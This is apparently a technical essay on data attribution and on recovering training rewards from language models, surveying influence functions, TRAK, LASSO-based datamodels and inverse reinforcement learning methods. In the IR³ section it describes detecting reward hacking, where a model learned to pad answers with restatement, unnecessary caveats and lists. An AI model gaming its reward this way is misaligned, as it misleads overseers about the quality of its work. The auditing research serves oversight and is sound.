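In the example with the values 1, 2, 3 and 10, the estimate of −1.5 was too small in magnitude because the formula used the curvature of all four examples, although removing one also removes its share of the curvature. Dividing by three instead of four gives the exact answer, −2. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) generalizes this correction by dividing each example's estimate by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage, or its share of the curvature in the directions it affects. Here h is 1/4, and −1.5/0.75 = −2. In least-squares regression the leverages add up to the number of parameters, so with twice as many examples as parameters, the average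 leverage is one half and the correction doubles a typical estimate.

They tested this on logistic regressions that classified images, emails and sounds, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples and then retraining. Ordinary influence functions usually underestimated the effect of the removal, while the rescaled version was close. The ordinary version was accurate when examples far outnumbered parameters or when the model was strongly regularized. It also underestimated the effect of a mislabeled image they had planted in the data, which is the kind of example an investigator most wants to find.

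Earlier guarantees of accuracy required the loss to curve upward strongly everywhere, which isn't true even of ordinary logistic regression. In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025), Rubinstein and Hopkins need this only near the estimated solution. For a simple logistic regression with n examples and d parameters, they work out how the error grows when k random examples are removed, provided k and d are much smaller than √n. The gap between the influence function and the better estimate, which updates the curvature, is about

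(k^1.5·d^0.5 + k^0.5·d^1.5)/n²,

ignoring constants and logarithms. The effect of the removal is itself about √(kd)/n in this setting, so the influence function's relative error is roughly (k + d)/n. It does well when both the removed examples and the parameters are few compared with the data.

Large neural networks do not meet these conditions, and Rubinstein and Hopkins say that significant questions remain about accuracy for such networks. Their results still matter indirectly, because some methods for neural networks first approximate the network with a logistic regression.

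### Checking scores by retraining

Anyone who doubts an assumption can compare its predictions with real training runs. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed what has become a standard test, the linear datamodeling score:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and measure the behavior.
3. Predict the behavior for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of its examples.
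4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the measurements.

A score of 1 means the method puts the subsets in exactly the right order. Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 trained models are enough for a reliable result.

A high score is evidence that the attributions predict the effects of changing the data, but it doesn't show that their scale or signs are correct. Multiplying every attribution by the same positive number leaves the order of the subsets unchanged, so the test can't detect an influence function that underestimates every effect by half. Adding the same number to every attribution also leaves the order unchanged, because all subsets have the same size. Attributions in which every example promotes the behavior can therefore score the same as attributions in which every example suppresses it.

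Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, tripled one influence method's score on the test by raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01. The best settings varied between models and datasets, and finding them by trial and error requires the retraining that attribution is meant to avoid. Wang and colleagues therefore developed a rule that needs no retraining. It calculates a number between 0 and 1 from the curvature and the gradients of the behavior, and picks the damping at which that number is 0.5. In their experiments, the rule usually did much better than no damping and often came close to the best value.

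A rule that works well on average may not settle a close comparison. With a threshold of 0.5, the rule selects damping of about 0.0135, and example Q scores higher than example P (3.94 to 3.65). Wang and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.6 works about as well, but it selects damping of about 0.0165, and P then scores higher than Q (3.52 to 3.35).

### Approximating the curvature and the gradients

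Even with well-chosen damping, the Hessian of a model with 32 billion weights is too large to use in full. It has about 10²¹ entries, so every method for large models has to simplify it, and each simplification adds an assumption.

Kronecker-factored curvature treats each layer of the network separately, replacing the layer's curvature matrix with the product of two much smaller matrices. One describes the layer's inputs, and the other describes the gradients that flow back into it. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces about 280 trillion entries to about 34 million. Sindlinger and colleagues consider it the most faithful, in theory, of the three approximations they tested.

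This method can find examples whose effects stay mostly within single layers, but it gives inaccurate scores to examples whose effects depend on how layers interact. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, both equal to 1. Raising a has the same effect as raising b, so if both weights change equally to fit an example, each needs only half the change that one would need alone. An approximation that treats the weights separately gives each the full change, which doubles the example's score. In a real network, this error can differ between examples and so change their ranking.

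Random projection compresses each gradient to a much shorter list of numbers by taking random combinations of its entries. Researchers usually justify this with a theorem that random projections roughly preserve distances. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, point out that influence depends on an inverse, which the theorem doesn't cover. Without damping, they prove, the compressed scores are reliable only if the short list has at least as many entries as the curvature matrix has non-flat directions, typically about one per training example. With damping, the required length depends on the effective dimension,

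Σ σ/(σ + λ),

where the sum runs over the curvatures σ. For the two curvatures 1 and 0.001, this is about 1.5 when λ is 0.001 and about 0.9 when λ is 0.1. Heavier damping makes compression easier because it discards flat directions, and with them any cause that acts mainly through those directions.

Compression adds another error when part of the behavior's gradient lies in directions where no training gradient has a component. That part should contribute nothing, but projection mixes it with the rest. This error probably affects behaviors unlike anything in the training data the most, and it shrinks as the compressed list gets longer.

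TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced along with the linear datamodeling score, combines several of these steps. It approximates the network with a logistic regression whose inputs are the network's gradients, compresses the gradients, estimates the effect of leaving out each example and averages over several trained models. It then sets small scores to zero, on the assumption that only a few examples matter for any one prediction. In the original tests, it could match methods that need thousands of trained models while using between a hundredth and a thousandth of the computation.

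Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, prove their main results for models with fewer parameters than examples. Linearization and projection can both cause large errors, so TRAK doesn't preserve the exact ranking of examples. It still separates strongly influential examples from weakly influential ones, though projection narrows the gap. If the projection keeps one dimension in 100, their bounds shrink by a factor of 100 for an example closely related to the behavior and by a factor of only 10 for an unrelated one. TRAK is therefore suited to finding a few dominant examples. When a behavior comes from thousands of weak influences, TRAK will miss them because it sets their scores to zero.

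TrackStar, a method designed for the pretraining data of language models, also compresses gradients, and it estimates the curvature from how the compressed gradients vary together. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a common practice of rescaling all gradients to the same length so that a few unusually large ones don't dominate. The score then reflects only whether an example pushes the model in the relevant direction, so an example that mattered because it pushed unusually hard doesn't score higher for it.

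### Regressions on training subsets

Another group of methods avoids curvature. One such method trains models on many random subsets of the data, then fits a regression that predicts the behavior from which examples each subset contained. *Datamodels* (2022) did this for every image in two collections. Each example's score is its coefficient in the regression. The LASSO, a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, sets most coefficients to zero.

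These regressions assume that the effects of different documents add together. Suppose a behavior depends on two documents, and each subset includes each document independently with a fixed probability. The table compares the coefficient each document would get, with unlimited data and no penalty, with the effect of adding it to a training set that already contains everything else.

| When the behavior appears | Effect of one document's presence in the full dataset | Coefficient, 50% subsets | Coefficient, 90% subsets |
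|---|---|---|---|
| With either document | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Only with both | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| With exactly one of the two | −1 | 0 | −0.8 |

At 50%, the regression, like the Shapley value, can't distinguish two documents that are each sufficient from two that are both necessary, and it detects no effect in the last case. It improves on leave-one-out retraining by giving duplicates some credit instead of none, but that credit halves with every further copy. Ten copies would get about 0.002 each, which the penalty would probably reduce to zero. Comparing subsets of different sizes would reveal much of this structure, but it requires training both sets of models.

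The penalty also allows the use of fewer subsets than there are training examples. Infinitely many sets of coefficients then fit the results, and the LASSO picks a sparse one, with few nonzero coefficients. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) relies on this to train fewer models than there are examples. When few of the true coefficients are nonzero, such methods can recover them. When many examples each matter a little, *Bad estimation, good prediction* (2025), a statistical study motivated by genetic data, shows that the LASSO can still predict well even though its coefficients are wrong. A high linear datamodeling score is therefore weak evidence that a particular document with a large coefficient caused the behavior.

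In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) apply sparse recovery to language models and describe attribution as an underdetermined inverse problem. For each subset of the training examples, they learn a small adjustment to the model's internal activity that imitates the effect of training on that subset, so they don't have to retrain the model. They then recover each example's score with the LASSO. They prove that a number of measurements proportional to k·log(n/k) is enough to find every score if only k of the n examples matter, the effects add up exactly, and the subsets overlap in a suitable way.

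In their largest experiment, n was about 11.4 million. For k = 50 the expression comes to about 617, which is below the 1,000 subsets they used. If 500 examples mattered, it would come to about 5,000, and the theorem would give little reason to trust the result. Dagli and colleagues note that their solutions were very sparse, but the penalty favors sparse solutions whether or not the real influences are sparse. They also train the adjustments to produce additive effects, which could hide interactions between examples. Still, STRIDE had the highest linear datamodeling scores of the methods they compared on pretraining data, and was more than 12 times faster than the strongest alternatives.

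Kernel surrogates do not assume that the effects of training components add up. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) shows that linear regressions and influence functions give nearly the same scores when interactions are weak. It replaces the linear fit with one that assumes only that training sets differing in few components give similar results. This fit can capture a behavior that appears when the training set includes exactly one of two components. Across the paper's experiments, its correlation with leave-one-out retraining was 25% higher than that of the linear methods.

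The new assumption also has a drawback. If adding a single component changes the behavior abruptly, two very similar training sets will give very different results, and the fit will tend to smooth the difference away. Zhang and colleagues also study whole training tasks rather than single documents. The possible interactions among millions of documents far outnumber the measurements anyone could feasibly make.

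### The case for relying on assumptions

A defender of these methods can argue that every measurement science regularizes. CT software, for example, has to favor some images over others that fit the readings almost as well. Radiologists trust the images it produces because people have compared its output with objects of known structure, and retraining allows a similar comparison for attribution.

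Some of these comparisons have gone well. In a small classification problem where effects were nearly additive, Zhang and colleagues found that predictions from influence functions had a correlation of 0.97 with the results of actual retraining, and those from linear regression 0.98. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) studied small language models trained on literary texts. They adjusted the model on a passage it had written and ranked the training texts by how much their losses changed. They then deleted the 20, 50 or 100 highest-ranked texts and retrained from scratch. This raised the loss on the passage more than deleting the texts selected by TrackStar or two search-based methods, though the test covered only four passages.

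Deleting the top-ranked texts and retraining the model tests a claim that an investigator would make. If the behavior weakens by more than the variation between training runs, the deleted texts together were a counterfactual cause. If the behavior persists, either the ranking was wrong or other texts were enough to produce it. Retraining can't show that the method found every cause, and it's practical mainly for small models or short stages such as fine-tuning. Exact replay of one run and tests with planted causes provide other kinds of evidence.

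An investigator who can do a few training runs doesn't have to rely on any one penalty. The choice between P and Q depended entirely on the damping, but retraining once without P and once without Q, with the same starting weights and data order, would show which mattered more in that run. The assumptions then only produce a list of candidates. Retraining can rule out an example that was listed by mistake, though a bad assumption can still leave the true cause off the list.

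## The view that sound assumptions suffice: reconstructing a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning also needs assumptions to choose one answer, because many rewards explain the same behavior. How much an investigator must assume depends on what they already know. Someone who has copies of a model from before and after a reinforcement learning stage, and knows how the developers ran that stage, can in principle calculate much of the reward directly.

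### Rules for choosing one reward

The maximum-margin rule picks the reward under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by the largest amount. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ng and Russell's original algorithm chose a reward this way. Doubling a reward doubles its margin, so the rule also needs a limit on the reward's size.

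For the agent that walks from A through B to C, both the original and the shaped reward make going on from B worth 0.1 more than waiting one step. But the shaped reward contains larger numbers, and scaling it down to the original's size, measured as the square root of the sum of squares, shrinks its margin to about 0.017. The rule therefore selects the original. Using this rule means assuming that the agent is optimal and that its true reward separates good behavior from bad about as sharply as a reward of that size can.

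Maximum entropy assumes the entropy-regularized agent described earlier, whose probability of making a choice falls exponentially as the choice gets worse. Many rewards still fit such an agent's policy, so maximum entropy supplies only a model of behavior, and selecting one reward requires another rule.

Economists follow one such rule when they fix the payoff of one action in advance. For a language model, an investigator could fix the reward for refusing at zero on every prompt. This assumes that the developers' reward treated all refusals alike.

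Belomestny and colleagues use least squares to choose one of the rewards that fit, giving more weight to the states and actions that occur most often. They prove how quickly an estimate approaches the chosen reward as the data grow. They also say that this choice does not remove the ambiguity, so the estimate can converge to the chosen reward even if the developers used a different one that also fits.

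Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each candidate reward, and updates it using the observed choices. The resulting distribution can show how much uncertainty about the reward remains. If every polite answer in the data is also long, only the prior determines how credit is split between politeness and length.

### Calculating reward gaps from two models

When developers train a model on a reward, they often subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The usual penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of π/π_ref over the trained model's answers. Here π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to an answer. For a prompt x with answers y, training tries to maximize

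E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π, π_ref).

The reward follows from the best possible policy in five steps:

1. Define π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x), where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z(x) − β·KL(π, π*).
3. Only the second term depends on π. The divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum.
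4. Taking logarithms in the definition gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).
5. For two answers to the same prompt, the term with Z(x) cancels:

r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = β[log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − log(π*(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x))].

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* and credit the expression for π* to Rafailov and colleagues (2023).

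An investigator can recover far more of the reward when it is assigned to whole answers than when potential shaping hides it. Each answer is then a single action, and the only ambiguity left is a constant for each prompt. The investigator can compare the rewards of two answers to the same prompt but can't tell whether rewards were generally higher on one prompt than on another.

Suppose β is 0.1 and a prompt has three possible answers:

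| Answer | Reference probability | Trained probability | Log of the ratio | Multiplied by β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.336 | 0.034 |
| Hedged answer | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.069 | −0.007 |
| Refusal | 0.20 | 0.02 | −2.303 | −0.230 |

The reward for the direct answer is about 0.041 higher than for the hedged answer and about 0.264 higher than for the refusal.

An investigator who ignored the reference model, and treated all three answers as equally likely before training, would get reward gaps of 0.092 and 0.356, and would mistake preferences the model already had for effects of the reward. The most probable answer may not even have the highest reward. Yang and colleagues show that the optimum can still favor a worse answer if the reference model strongly preferred it. With β at 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's odds by only about 2.7, which can't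 overcome initial odds of ten to one against it.

### What the calculation requires

The formula gives the right reward gaps only if the investigator has the following:

- **Both models.** The reference model has to be the one that the penalty used.
- **The value of β.** Without it, the investigator learns the ratio of the two gaps (about 6.5 here) but not their size. If the developers used no penalty, the optimum always gives the highest-scoring answer, and the ratios reveal nothing about how the others rank.
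- **A converged optimum.** Real training stops after a limited number of updates. It also learns directly only from the answers it uses, and changes the probabilities of all others as a side effect.
- **A single training stage.** Suppose two stages used rewards r1 and r2 with penalties β1 and β2, each measured from the model that the stage started with. The log ratio between the last model and the first then equals r1/β1 + r2/β2, plus a constant for each prompt. As in the example with two data sources, this reveals the total but not the split. A checkpoint saved between the stages would separate them.

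The result doesn't show whether these conditions hold, because the formula produces a reward even if the two models differ only by supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward.

An investigator who can only sample answers also has to estimate the probabilities. In 100 samples from the trained model, the refusal appears twice on average. If it appears once, and the other estimates are exact, the estimated gap between it and the direct answer grows by 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07. If it never appears, the estimated gap is infinite. Neither result would be unusual, since the chance of exactly one refusal is 27% and of none is 13%.

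Adding an imaginary sample of each answer to the counts keeps the gap finite. With 71 direct answers, 29 hedged answers and no refusals, adding one sample of each gives a gap of 0.34, while adding half a sample of each gives 0.40. The arbitrary choice of how much to add therefore affects the estimate most for the answer that training suppressed most, which may be the one the investigator cares about.

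Long answers almost never repeat, so methods for language models fit a function that scores an answer by its features instead of counting how often each answer occurs. This adds an assumption about which answers are alike.

### Recovering a reward for avoiding toxic language

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues made an early attempt in *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), using Pythia models with 70 and 410 million weights. They trained the models to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward with a maximum-margin method. The inferred reward was a linear function of a model's internal representation of a text, fitted to score non-toxic answers from the trained model above toxic answers from the reference model.

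The inferred rewards separated toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. This test against labels is easy because the choice of answers to compare had already built toxicity into the method. Joselowitz and colleagues compared inferred and true rewards in a toy task with 500 short sentences, each pairing a subject with an adjective. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.40, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

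They also trained new models on the inferred rewards. For the smaller model, the measured probability of toxic text fell from 12.4% to 6.2% with the inferred reward and to 6.7% with the original reward. For the larger model, neither reward made much difference.

The ambiguity appeared in practice too. Joselowitz and colleagues saved 60 versions of the smaller model's inferred reward during fitting. Eight of them classified toxicity about equally well, but some mainly penalized toxic text while others mainly rewarded harmless text. The researchers consider this a strength, since developers can choose the version that suits their purpose, but it doesn't help an auditor who wants to know which reward shaped the model.

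Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, tried to measure this ambiguity with Bayesian inference. They studied six models with 70 million to about 1 billion weights, again using a toxicity classifier as the true reward. Their candidate rewards were linear functions of fixed text features, with a normal prior centered on zero, which plays the same role as Tikhonov's penalty.

They paired each answer from the trained model with one from the reference model and assumed that the trained model's answer wins with probability

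1/(1 + exp(−α × reward gap)),

where α is a fixed constant. They divided the pairs into five rounds and used the distribution from each round as the prior for the next.

Over the five rounds, the distribution for a Llama model with 1 billion weights narrowed and its predictions improved. Bou and colleagues tested whether the inferred reward could distinguish the two models' answers, whether it matched toxicity labels, and whether a new model trained on it behaved like the original. These checks against labels and behavior support the inferred reward less directly than a comparison with the classifier's scores would.

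A new model trained on the reward from the first round avoided toxic words by drifting off topic, repeating itself and breaking off abruptly. Training on rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did, without these problems. The first-round failure shows that a reward fitted to existing answers can become unreliable once a model optimizes it, because optimization leads to answers unlike any in the data.

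Bou and colleagues treat the narrowing distribution as evidence that the ambiguity shrank, but their approximation can exaggerate the narrowing because it treats the reward's weights as independent. Suppose two weights each have a prior variance of 1, and the data measure only their sum, with an error variance of 0.01. Each weight's variance then falls only to about 0.5, because one weight can rise while the other falls without changing the sum, but the approximation would put it at about 0.01. An auditor would wrongly conclude that the data had determined each weight rather than just their sum.

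The inferred reward also became more uncertain the farther texts were from the training data (correlation 0.989). This is a useful warning signal, but a linear reward with uncertain weights almost has to behave this way.

### Learning the log ratio by comparison

A more direct use of the log-ratio formula comes from Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*. Their method needs only samples from the two models. For each prompt, they mix one answer from the trained model with four from the reference model, and train a separate network to pick out the trained model's answer. The network gives every answer a score, and the predicted probability that answer i came from the trained model is

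exp(score of i)/(sum of exp(score) over all five answers).

Beigi and colleagues prove that Z(x) and the reference probabilities cancel out of this expression, so the method never has to calculate them. The best possible scores are the log ratios plus a constant for each prompt.

The earlier example shows why this works. Suppose a pair contains a direct answer and a refusal, one from each model. The probability that the trained model answers directly and the reference model refuses is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the probability of the reverse is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. The odds that the direct answer came from the trained model are 14 to 1, and 0.1 × log 14 is 0.264, the same gap as before. A network that guesses as well as possible which model wrote which response has therefore learned the reward gap.

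To check the method against true rewards, Beigi and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on each of five known reward models. Spearman rank correlations between the inferred and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum. The inferred reward was higher for the same answer as the true reward in 84% to 88% of pairs. Using 50,000 pairs of answers instead of 5,000 raised the correlation from 0.79 to 0.89, and doubling that to 100,000 brought no clear improvement.

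This is good evidence that sound assumptions can largely determine a reward. But the experiments were close to the formula's ideal case. They used the right reference model and a known training procedure, and an outside investigator would often have neither.

Beigi and colleagues also trained new models on the inferred rewards. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred their answers to those of the original trained models 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. Direct preference optimization did slightly better without a separate reward network. It trained the reference model to prefer the trained model's answers to its own, and reached 49.6% in a comparison where the inferred reward reached 48.1%. Reproducing the behavior is therefore weaker evidence for an inferred reward than its correlation with the true reward.

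The method's last part looks for reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in its reward. It breaks the inferred reward into many features and flags those that contribute unusually strongly on known examples of hacking. For a model that had learned to write overlong answers, it flagged 22 features, which fell into four groups: elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this needs roughly 100 to 500 labeled examples, so an investigator has to suspect a particular kind of hacking before looking for its causes.

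### Describing a known reward in words

Developers who have the reward may still not know what it encourages, since it is often a large neural network. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, developed Obj-Disco to describe such a reward in plain language. It uses checkpoints from training as well as the true reward's scores, so it explains a known reward and doesn't infer an unknown one from behavior. The method repeats four steps:

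1. Find prompts where the current description predicts the true reward poorly.
2. Show a language model how the answers to these prompts changed during training, and ask it to propose objectives that might explain the change.
3. Select the objective that most reduces the prediction error. Keep it if other language models can score answers for it consistently and the scores follow a smooth trend across checkpoints.
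4. Fit a weight for each objective, so that together they match the true scores as closely as possible.

Chen and colleagues tested the descriptions by training new models on them. These models earned over 90% as much true reward as models trained on the true reward itself. This ratio can overstate how well the descriptions work, because it doesn't subtract what the model earned before training. If training raised the average reward from 0.80 to 0.88, the model would already score 91% before training.

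One case study used a reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. Obj-Disco reported a harmful objective in 58.8% of 34 runs, while asking a language model for all the objectives at once never did. A version of Obj-Disco limited to 15 objectives prepared in advance found one in 44.1% of runs, a difference that could be due to chance.

The descriptions varied between runs. One included "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts", and another "reduce explicit endorsement of illegal or harmful activities". Different descriptions can fit the same scores, so even complete access to the reward doesn't determine a unique description.

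### Wordings that training never reached

A model's log ratio against its reference model, multiplied by β, is called its implicit reward. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that this reward can generalize badly to new wordings. They compared it with an explicit reward model, which adds a scoring layer to a language model's internal representation, and trained both kinds of model on the same pairs of better and worse answers.

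In one experiment, the better answers agreed with a statement and the worse ones disagreed. Explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original wordings perfectly. When Razin and colleagues paraphrased the answers, the explicit rewards still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. Their analysis suggests that the implicit rewards did so much worse than chance because training that makes one wording more likely can make another with the same meaning less likely, since the two compete for probability in similar contexts.

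The weakness of implicit rewards is specific to wording. When Razin and colleagues trained models on general conversation and tested them on mathematics and code, the implicit rewards performed as well as or better than the explicit ones.

The paraphrase result matters because reconstructing the reward requires a converged optimum. At the exact optimum, every answer's probability would reflect its reward, even if the answer were a paraphrase that training never used. In practice, a low log ratio might mean either that a wording had a low reward or that training never reached it. Razin and colleagues trained on fixed pairs of answers. The problem may be smaller in reinforcement learning, where the model generates many wordings itself.

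Log ratios can also contain information that samples lack. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained models to recognize routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The implicit rewards ranked valid routes above invalid ones with 99% accuracy, yet the models never produced a valid route. An investigator with access to output probabilities could find this preference by testing valid routes, while a method that relies on samples would have no valid routes to learn from.

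Beigi and colleagues argue that their method only needs to recover a reward that faithfully explains how the model's behavior changed, not the exact reward used in training. This is a reasonable aim for a developer who wants to know what a training stage did to a model, and it needs fewer assumptions than recovering the exact reward.

But the two aims can conflict for wordings that didn't come up in training. A separate reward network may give a paraphrase a high score because it means something similar to a rewarded answer, even if training made the model less likely to write it. The high score may be closer to the developers' reward, while the log ratio describes the change in behavior exactly. The correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 suggest that inferred and true rewards largely agreed on the answers Beigi and colleagues tested, but they don't show how well the rewards would agree on unfamiliar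 wordings.

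## The view that a narrower question has a stable answer

A reward that explains how a model changed can be useful even if it isn't the exact reward the developers used. The third answer extends this idea to training causes in general. The investigator looks for a quantity that is nearly the same under every cause that fits the observations, rather than trying to reconstruct the whole cause. In the example with two data sources, the investigator can recover x1 + x2 but not how that total is split between the sources.

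Geophysicists have worked this way since the 1960s, because measurements at the surface cannot determine the Earth's structure at every point. *Linear inference problems with deterministic constraints* (Al-Attar, 2021) distinguishes inverse problems, which aim to recover the whole unknown, from inference problems, which aim to estimate a few chosen numbers. One example is the density of two large regions at the bottom of the Earth's mantle where seismic shear waves travel slowly. The available observations depend only on broad averages of density there, so any detailed map will be too smooth and its uncertainty hard to calculate. Finding the average density of each region means estimating only two numbers.

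### Averages that the data can determine

Backus and Gilbert (1970) showed that some sets of measurements determine local averages of the Earth's structure at various depths, but not its fine detail. Averages over smaller regions have larger errors. *SOLA tomography in a nutshell* (Zaroli, 2021) gives the example of shear-wave speed 321 km below Paris. An estimate of the speed at that exact point would have an infinite margin of error, but an estimate of the average speed in a large enough volume around it can have a margin small enough to be useful.

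For linear problems, the method has four steps:

1. Give each measurement bᵢ a weight cᵢ, and use the sum of all the cᵢbᵢ as the estimate.
2. Work out what this estimate averages. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the unknown, so the estimate is one too. Its weights on the unknown form the averaging kernel, and they must add up to 1.
3. Calculate the error. If the measurements have independent errors with standard deviations σᵢ, the estimate has a standard deviation of √(Σ(cᵢσᵢ)²).
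4. Choose the weights that best balance a narrow averaging kernel against a small error.

The two-source example shows how steep this trade-off can be. The table gives the error of several averages of x1 and x2 as a multiple of the error in one reading.

| Share of x1 in the average | Share of x2 | Weights on the two readings | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 |
| 51% | 49% | 2.51 and −2 | 3.2 |
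| 75% | 25% | 50.75 and −50 | 71 |
| 100% | 0% | 101 and −100 | 142 |

If each reading has an error of 0.01, the even average has an error of 0.005. The first source alone has an error of about 1.4, larger than the strength an investigator is trying to measure.

Some averages still can't be determined from the data. Al-Attar considers a continuous function on a sphere whose exact values are known at a finite number of points. These values don't limit the function's average over the sphere, because the function could rise or fall by any amount between the points. Capping the function's height doesn't help, since every average that the cap allows is still possible after the measurements. Limiting how steeply the function can change should help. So a narrower question can still need an assumption, and the investigator has to check that the assumption is the right kind.

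### Restricting the candidates

Another approach still aims to recover the full cause, but limits the candidates in advance. Koch, Rüland and Salo (2020), in *On instability mechanisms for inverse problems*, state the basic result. Suppose the forward map F is continuous and never gives two causes the same effect, and suppose the set of candidates is compact. For causes described by finitely many numbers, compact means that the set is bounded and includes its own boundary. Then there is a function ω, which shrinks to zero as its argument does, such that any two candidates x and x′ satisfy

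distance(x, x′) ≤ ω(distance(F(x), F(x′))).

This is conditional stability. It holds because, if pairs of candidates could remain a fixed distance apart while their effects became arbitrarily close, compactness would imply that two different candidates have exactly the same effect.

Restricting the solution can limit the error caused by Hadamard's ripples. Suppose we know that the solution never exceeds M at distance 1 from the line. A ripple of height a on the line then has a height of at most √(aM) at distance 1/2. With M = 1, an undetected ripple of 0.0001 can cause an error of at most 0.01 there, whereas without the restriction the error has no limit. *Notes on unique continuation properties for Partial Differential Equations* (2023) describes such a restriction as equivalent to adding prior information.

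Conditional stability can still be too weak to be useful. The Calderón problem is to infer the electrical conductivity inside an object from measurements at its surface. For a closely related problem in three dimensions, Koch and colleagues give an error bound proportional to |log t|^(−2/5), where t is the measurement error. If the measurement error is one in a thousand, halving this bound would require reducing it to about one in 10¹⁷. They also note that stability improves if finitely many numbers describe the unknown.

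The singular values show how severe the instability is. Bednarski and Roith prove that a broad class of linear problems with infinitely many unknowns has a discontinuous inverse. The forward map compresses its inputs so much that, among infinitely many perpendicular causes of size 1, some pairs have effects that are arbitrarily close together, even though the causes are √2 apart.

How much one can recover depends on how fast the singular values fall. Suppose the causes have size 1 and the readings have an error of 0.001. If the kth singular value is 1/k, about 1,000 independent directions have effects larger than the error, and readings ten times as precise would raise the number to about 10,000. If the kth singular value is e^(−k), only six directions have effects larger than the error, and readings ten times as precise would add three. Koch and colleagues classify the inversion behind a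 two-dimensional CT scan as mildly ill-posed, but it can become severely ill-posed when data are missing.

Conditional stability also requires uniqueness, so an investigator cannot use it to distinguish between two copies of a document, or between two rewards that differ by potential shaping. The investigator would first have to treat each equivalence class as a single candidate.

### What the prior decides

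*On the well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems* (Latz, 2019) proves that Bayesian inference is well-posed under mild conditions, even when the original problem is not. If noise can take any value, every candidate fits the observations with a suitable error, so the original problem has no unique solution. The posterior (the updated probability distribution over candidates) still exists, is unique and changes continuously with the data. Normally distributed errors on finitely many measurements are enough to guarantee this.

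The result allows the forward map to be a black box, so in principle it covers neural network training. But it gives no rate, so an investigator can't use it to calculate how far the posterior would move if a reading changed by half a percent.

A stable posterior may also depend little on the data. Suppose the strengths of the two sources, x1 and x2, each have a prior standard deviation of 1, and each reading has an error of 0.01. The readings reduce the standard deviation of x1 + x2 from 1.41 to 0.008, but that of x1 − x2 only from 1.41 to 1.27. With readings of 2 and 2.02, a prior centered on (0, 2) gives a posterior centered on (0, 2), while a prior centered on (2, 0) gives one centered on about (1.61, 0.40). Two investigators with these priors would therefore agree on the total but attribute most of it to different sources.

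*Dimension-independent likelihood-informed MCMC* (2014) calls directions such as x1 − x2 prior-dominated, and describes an approximation in which the posterior along them equals the prior. *Local Information Operators for Spatial Identifiability in Distributed-Parameter Inverse Problems* (2026) gives a way to choose which directions to keep. One of its thresholds keeps only the directions whose variance the data reduce by at least half. The total easily meets this threshold, but the split does not, because its variance falls by about 20%.

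Researchers can report this information with their results. *Spatial distribution of interstellar dust in the Sun vicinity* (2010) calculates an averaging index for each part of a map of interstellar dust. An index near 1 means that the map shows a local average of the real dust, while an index near 0 means that it stays close to the prior regardless of the dust there. A similar number beside each attribution score would show how much of the score came from the penalty.

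### From averages to groups of documents

An investigator might hope that the total effect of a group of documents is stable even when the effects of individual documents are uncertain. If the effects of small changes to the training data add up, a matrix links each document's weight in training to each measured behavior. Its small singular values correspond to changes in the data that barely affect any of those behaviors. Moving weight from one paraphrase of a fact to another is probably such a change, while removing every paraphrase is not.

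Grouping documents also leaves fewer unknowns to estimate. With a million documents and 1,000 measured behaviors, at least 999,000 independent combinations of document effects would have no effect on the measurements, so their estimates would depend only on the prior. With 50 groups of documents, the measurements could in principle determine every group's effect.

But this is only an analogy. Training is nonlinear, so the effect of a group of documents isn't necessarily the sum of their separate effects. For example, when two documents state the same fact, their combined effect differs from that sum.

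Groups of documents also lack natural boundaries because, unlike points below Paris, documents are neighbors only under some chosen measure of similarity. Subliminal learning shows that similarity in meaning can be the wrong measure.

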